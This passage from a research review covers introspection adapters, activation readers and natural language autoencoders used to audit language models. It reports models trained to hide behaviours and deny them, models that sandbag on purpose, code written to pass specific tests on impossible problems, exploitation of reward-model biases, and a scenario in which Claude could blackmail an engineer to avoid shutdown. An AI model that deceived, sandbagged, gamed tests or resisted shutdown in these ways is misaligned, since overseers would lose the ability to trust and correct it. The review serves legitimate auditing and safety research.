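| Llama 3.1 8B | Patching | 48.6 | 41.7 |
| Qwen3 8B | Removing a hint | 83.4 | 58.1 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Removing a hint | 63.8 | 56.7 |

Each model explained itself better than the other model explained it, so the difference can't be only because one of them learns better. Before training, Qwen matched only 5.0% of the patching labels and 8.9% of the hint labels.

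However, the patching scores depend little on reading the patched activation. When the researchers trained Qwen without showing it the activation, it still scored 59.9, more than Llama scored with it. Without the activation, Llama's score for explaining itself fell only from 48.6 to 45.2.

One reason is that a patch's effect can often be predicted from its location. The prompts listed possible answers, and the researchers sometimes patched the option that matched the original answer. In Llama's training data, such patches changed the output 96% of the time in the second quarter of the layers and 11% of the time in the last quarter. An explainer could learn this pattern without using any information about the inserted vector.

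Both explainers could learn that pattern, so it doesn't account for the advantage at self-explanation. In about half of the examples, though, the output stays the same, and the correct explanation has to state that output. A model can find its own usual output by answering the question. If the advantage comes from this, it is another case of self-simulation rather than a report on the patched state.

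### What the labels inherit from the tool

Patching labels leave little room for error because they record the outcome of an experiment, but feature labels are interpretations, and many of those in the catalogue are poor. Li and colleagues examined 100 descriptions that the judge had given the lowest score. Vague or incorrect catalogue labels accounted for 43.5% of the failures, features too rarely active to describe well for 18%, and mistakes by the judge for 11%. Only about 27% were clear errors by the explainer. For example, the catalogue labels one feature that responds to phrases like "rather than" as "technical terms and phrases related to computational or algorithmic processes", while the explainer correctly described it as marking comparisons and contrasts.

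Errors like that may do little harm if they are unrelated to anything the explainer can detect, because the correct description is then still its best prediction. Random errors by a judge likewise leave the direct translator with the best score. The trained explainer's descriptions scored 45.1 with the simulator, slightly above the 43.3 for the catalogue's descriptions. But the researchers had trained the simulator on Neuronpedia labels too, so it may give higher scores to descriptions in the catalogue's style.

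Systematic gaps are more serious. Every feature label describes only the inputs that activate a direction, not what the direction does to the output. A direction might respond to failing tests and also push the assistant towards deleting them. An explainer trained on these labels would learn to report only the response to failing tests, and the loss would never correct the omission.

### Planting a behaviour and training the model to report it

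Trainers don't need a tool to measure an internal state if they create the state themselves. The team that overwrote neurons with random values did this for single numbers. In *Introspection Adapters*, a project of Anthropic's fellowship programme, Shenoy, Yang and colleagues (2026) did it for whole behaviours.

They started with one model, M, which in most experiments was Llama 3.3 70B. They fine-tuned hundreds of copies, each with its own low-rank adapter Δᵢ and its own behaviour. One copy brings up tidal pools in any context, another adds errors only when asked to fix spelling, and another always recommends the cheapest home. They then trained a single further adapter, A, that works on all the copies and makes each one describe its behaviour when asked a general question, such as whether it has any unusual characteristics:

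L(A) = −E[ log p( y | x; M + Δᵢ + A ) ]

Here x is the question and y is the correct description for copy i. Because A is the same for every copy and the question need not mention the behaviour, only the copy's own weights can indicate which description to give. In the earlier experiments, a reporter could often do well by reading the transcript, but here the transcript is nearly empty. The report has to change when Δᵢ does, so the training rewards a form of grounding.

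The researchers added a second stage to reduce invented reports. They collected reports from held-out copies and had a judge model rate the reports' accuracy. They then trained A to prefer accurate reports over inaccurate ones, and true descriptions over descriptions of unrelated behaviours.

The labels describe a copy's training more accurately than its behaviour. Some copies trained on rare quirks never showed the quirk when tested, so their labels described something they didn't do. Leaving these copies out made no significant difference in a check on a smaller model. The trainer knows what a copy was trained to do, but has to infer the internal state that training produced.

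### How well the adapters work

The main test was AuditBench, a set of 56 models trained to have hidden behaviours and to deny them. The 14 behaviours include flattering users and covertly favouring one country. An investigator model questions each model with the help of an auditing tool, then makes ten guesses about its hidden behaviour. It succeeds if any guess is right. The investigator succeeded 59% of the time with the introspection adapter, 53% with the next-best tool, and 44% with the best of the earlier tools that examine a model's internals.

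The adapter's lead over the next-best tool is modest, and many of its ten guesses per model could be wrong. But it correctly described 50 of the 56 models at least once, even though their developers had trained them not to confess. At least some of that training must have suppressed the report without removing the information behind it.

Shenoy and colleagues then tested the adapter on two models that a UK government team had trained to underperform on purpose (sandbag). In the original study, ten detection methods had failed to identify such models reliably. With the adapter, the two models claimed some kind of sandbagging in 33.0% of their answers, compared with 15.8% for AuditBench models that do not sandbag.

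A single claim is therefore weak evidence. If one model in ten sandbags, hearing one claim raises the probability from 10% to about 19%:

0.1 × 0.330 / (0.1 × 0.330 + 0.9 × 0.158) ≈ 0.19

An auditor can ask many times and measure the rate precisely, but would also need to know how much it varies among ordinary models. The researchers had no harmless fine-tuned version of the 70-billion-parameter model to use as a control. The details of the reports were also usually wrong, and mostly followed the pattern of the adapter's training examples, such as answering current-events questions incorrectly unless the user supplies a password. The researchers acknowledge that the adapter may have responded to some other similarity between these models and its training set.

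Invented reports are a general weakness. When the adapter is applied to a model with none of the planted behaviours, it tends to report behaviours from its training set. Including many harmless role-playing models in that set cut correct reports on harmful AuditBench behaviours from 40.5% to 25.6%, perhaps because the adapter had learned to expect harmless answers. The reports therefore depend on both the model's weights and what the adapter has learned to expect.

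In the Qwen3 family, the adapter worked much better on larger models. The rate of correct reports of new behaviours from the training categories rose from 37.7% with 0.6 billion parameters to 77.3% with 14 billion. Without the adapter, it stayed below 10% at every size. Training on more categories of behaviour also helped, but on AuditBench the 14-billion-parameter model's rate rose only from 1.9% with one category to 10.0% with five, and then stopped improving.

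### Does the adapter reveal self-knowledge?

Very small adapters also work. In Qwen3 14B, adding one fixed vector to the activations at a single layer more than doubled the rate of correct reports. A fixed vector can't contain hundreds of different descriptions, so each copy must already contain the information, and the vector only makes the copy more likely to report it. Shenoy and colleagues conclude that the adapter mostly elicits an existing ability.

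Whether the copies recognise anything about themselves is less clear. Fine-tuning a copy to mention tidal pools makes those words more likely everywhere. If the adapter makes the copy begin "I tend to bring up", the words "tidal pools" may follow just because they have become more likely, as when a stimulated network completes "I am thinking about" with "love". This explanation works less well for conditional behaviours, where the report has to state both the trigger and the response. The researchers don't claim that their method produces introspection in the strict sense.

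One of their tests used models whose developers had trained them to comply with harmful requests written in a cipher. With the adapter, and another model summarising the answers into five guesses, the reports identified the loss of refusals 57.8% of the time but never mentioned the cipher. The ciphers' names had appeared only in users' messages during training, so the models had never practised writing them. This is consistent with the adapter bringing out what fine-tuning taught a model to produce. But the adapter might also guess "I comply with harmful requests" only because it has learned to expect harmful behaviour.

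### Behaviours and motives that the labels leave out

Developers would most like to know about behaviours that their ordinary training produced by accident. To test whether an adapter could report such behaviours, the researchers started with a model that already had an AuditBench behaviour. In one case, the model wrote code that passed specific tests for impossible problems and presented it as a complete solution. The researchers then planted other behaviours in copies of this model and trained an adapter to report only the planted ones.

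| When the model acquired the behaviour | Correct reports of the two behaviours tested |
|---|---|
| After the adapter's training | 22% and 26% |
| Before the adapter's training | 8% and 10% |
| Either, with no adapter | 0% |

The drop may come from the labels. Every copy used to train the second adapter already had the older behaviour, but no label mentioned it, so the training rewarded answers that left it out. An adapter may also learn to report how a copy differs from the model it started from. Either way, planted behaviours are an imperfect substitute for behaviours a developer doesn't know about, which the adapter reported less than half as often.

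A further gap is that a model tested with the adapter never stated its core objective, which was to get high scores from a reward model. It was a Llama model that exploits fictional biases in the reward model, the same kind that Dietz and colleagues used to test their honest persona. Over 100 questions, the adapter brought out 16 of the model's 52 biased behaviours, compared with 2 without it. The model had picked up one of the 16 without direct training.

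This follows from the adapter's training labels. Each describes something a copy does, usually one behaviour, and none describes a common purpose behind many behaviours. A coding assistant with the adapter might report that it writes code to pass specific tests, which would be valuable, but the labels give it no practice at reporting whether it was trying to fix a bug. A trainer might also plant purposes, but would then have to establish that the model had acquired the purpose and not just habits that fit it.

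### Reading activations without asking the model

An activation reader is a second model that receives activations from the target model and writes about them, which avoids using the target's own report. In the simplest versions, the reader is a copy of the target with no further training, and an activation is inserted into a prompt such as "The meaning of the word … is".

Activation oracles go further by training the reader on questions and answers. They extend Latent Interpretation Tuning, in which the reader receives the target's activations on a text, but not the text itself, and learns to answer questions about the text. The trainers know the text, so they know the right answers. However, these labels describe the text, and an auditor wants to know how the target interpreted it.

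A natural language autoencoder needs no labels. As Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) explains, it uses two further copies of the target. The verbalizer V turns an activation h into text, and the reconstructor R turns the text back into an activation. Reinforcement learning trains them together to make the reconstruction close to the original:

minimise E[ d( h, R(V(h)) ) ]

where d measures the difference between two activations. A description scores well if it lets the reconstructor recover the activation, so the trainer doesn't need to know what the activation represents.

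This removes one source of error, but the reward still does not measure truth. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, acknowledge that the training does not explicitly reward faithful or even readable descriptions. They found that the descriptions nevertheless became more informative during training in three Claude models. For example, the descriptions could reveal a user's gender or occupation when the context implied it.

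The incentive could favor bad descriptions in at least two ways. The reconstructor starts as a copy of the target, so it could recover much of an activation from a description that simply repeated the input. A false detail also does little harm to the reconstruction if it suggests the right general theme. Anthropic reports that the descriptions do include invented details, and one attributed the phrase "Wearing my white jacket" to a context that did not contain it. Anyone can catch such an error by checking the transcript, but that check doesn't work for an invented claim about the model's reasoning. Anthropic therefore looks for themes that recur across descriptions and tries to confirm them by other methods before relying on them.

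### Do readers add anything to the input?

A network computes its activations from its input text, so they contain a lot of information about that text. If a reader recovers the text from the activations and then answers from its own knowledge, an auditor learns nothing new about the target from the answer.

Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?* They used six kinds of fact from earlier evaluations of readers, such as a country's currency or an athlete's sport. The target and the reader were copies of the same model. The researchers compared readers that saw the target's activations with an ordinary copy that saw only the text.

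| Method | What it sees | Llama 3.1 8B | Ministral 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Latent Interpretation Tuning | All activations at a layer | 0.64 | 0.61 |
| Untrained reader (Patchscopes) | One activation | 0.38 | 0.27 |
| Ordinary copy | The text | 0.64 | 0.68 |

The figures are the average share of correct answers. Neither reader did better on average than the copy with no access to activations. Because that copy has the same knowledge as the target, high scores on these tests are not evidence that a reader is using the target's knowledge, though the readers may have been.

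The researchers then trained another model to reconstruct the input text from Llama's activations, and gave the reconstructed text to an ordinary copy of Llama. The copy's accuracy again averaged about 0.64. The activations evidently preserve the text well enough for a reader to answer by recovering it. In another experiment, the reader and the target had learned different information, and the readers often answered from what they had learned themselves. For example, when asked where a character called Alice comes from, a reader may answer with what it has learned about Alice instead of what the target has learned.

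An auditor who asked a reader how sure the target was about the Treaty of Tordesillas could be misled in the same way. The reader could recover the question and report how sure it would be itself. It would then resemble the human simulator in the vault example, except that the observer it simulates is another language model. If the reader is a copy of the target, its answer may often match the target's confidence, but further training of the target could make the two differ.

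### What Anthropic uses its readers for

Anthropic has used natural language autoencoders to look for cases where Claude suspects it is in a safety test but doesn't say so. In one simulation, Claude could blackmail an engineer to avoid being shut down. It declined and wrote nothing about a test, but the autoencoder's description of its activations included "This feels like a constructed scenario designed to manipulate me."

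| Situation | Cases where descriptions indicate awareness of a test |
|---|---|
| Test of whether Claude takes destructive actions while coding | 16% |
| SWE-bench Verified, a coding benchmark | 26% |
| Conversations with users who allowed training on their data | under 1% |

We would expect the contrast between tests and real conversations if the descriptions reflect Claude's suspicions, but also if the verbalizer, itself a copy of Claude, recovers an artificial-looking scenario and classifies it as a test on its own. To help distinguish these explanations, researchers could give an ordinary copy of Claude only the transcripts and count how often it classifies them as tests. If it did so about as often and in the same cases, the percentages might be weak evidence of what the original model represented. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues did check their case studies with other methods, including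 variations on the prompts and other interpretability tools.

The results of an auditing game are harder to explain this way. Anthropic trained a version of Claude 3.5 Haiku to have one hidden motive behind dozens of odd habits, such as putting chocolate in every recipe. Auditors with a natural language autoencoder, but without access to the data that had instilled the motive, identified it only 12–15% of the time. Without the autoencoder, they succeeded less than 3% of the time, even with other interpretability tools. An ordinary conversation about recipes doesn't reveal the motive, so recovering the input would not have been enough to identify it. The introspection adapter never named the underlying objective of the similarly trained model it was tested on, although that test used generic questions and no auditor.

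Readers gave no such advantage in the CHIVE experiments on ordinary conversations, so how much they help may depend on whether the text already suggests the important state.

Anthropic nevertheless sees a growing need for tools that look inside its models. In *Interpretability team priorities update* (3 December 2026), Lindsey says the company's interpretability team has shifted from trying to understand networks completely to research that can help with safety within 6 to 18 months. One reason is that newer models do more of their reasoning without writing it down. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without written reasoning, and OpenAI has reported that GPT-6 Astra's reasoning is harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's. Lindsey argues that this makes it more urgent to improve, evaluate and deploy monitoring methods that inspect activations directly.

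A natural language autoencoder generates hundreds of tokens for each activation, so it is impractical to use one on every word of a long transcript or to monitor a whole training run.

A tool that sometimes invents details is better suited to monitoring than to labelling. When a reader used for monitoring wrongly reports that the assistant was trying to get past a test, an investigator can check the code and dismiss the alarm. If a trainer used the reader's text as the correct answer for the assistant's self-report, the assistant would be trained to repeat the same mistake. As with rewards based on probes, the assistant would do best by predicting what the reader will write. The trainer would also lose the reader as an independent check, because training would have rewarded the assistant for agreeing with it.
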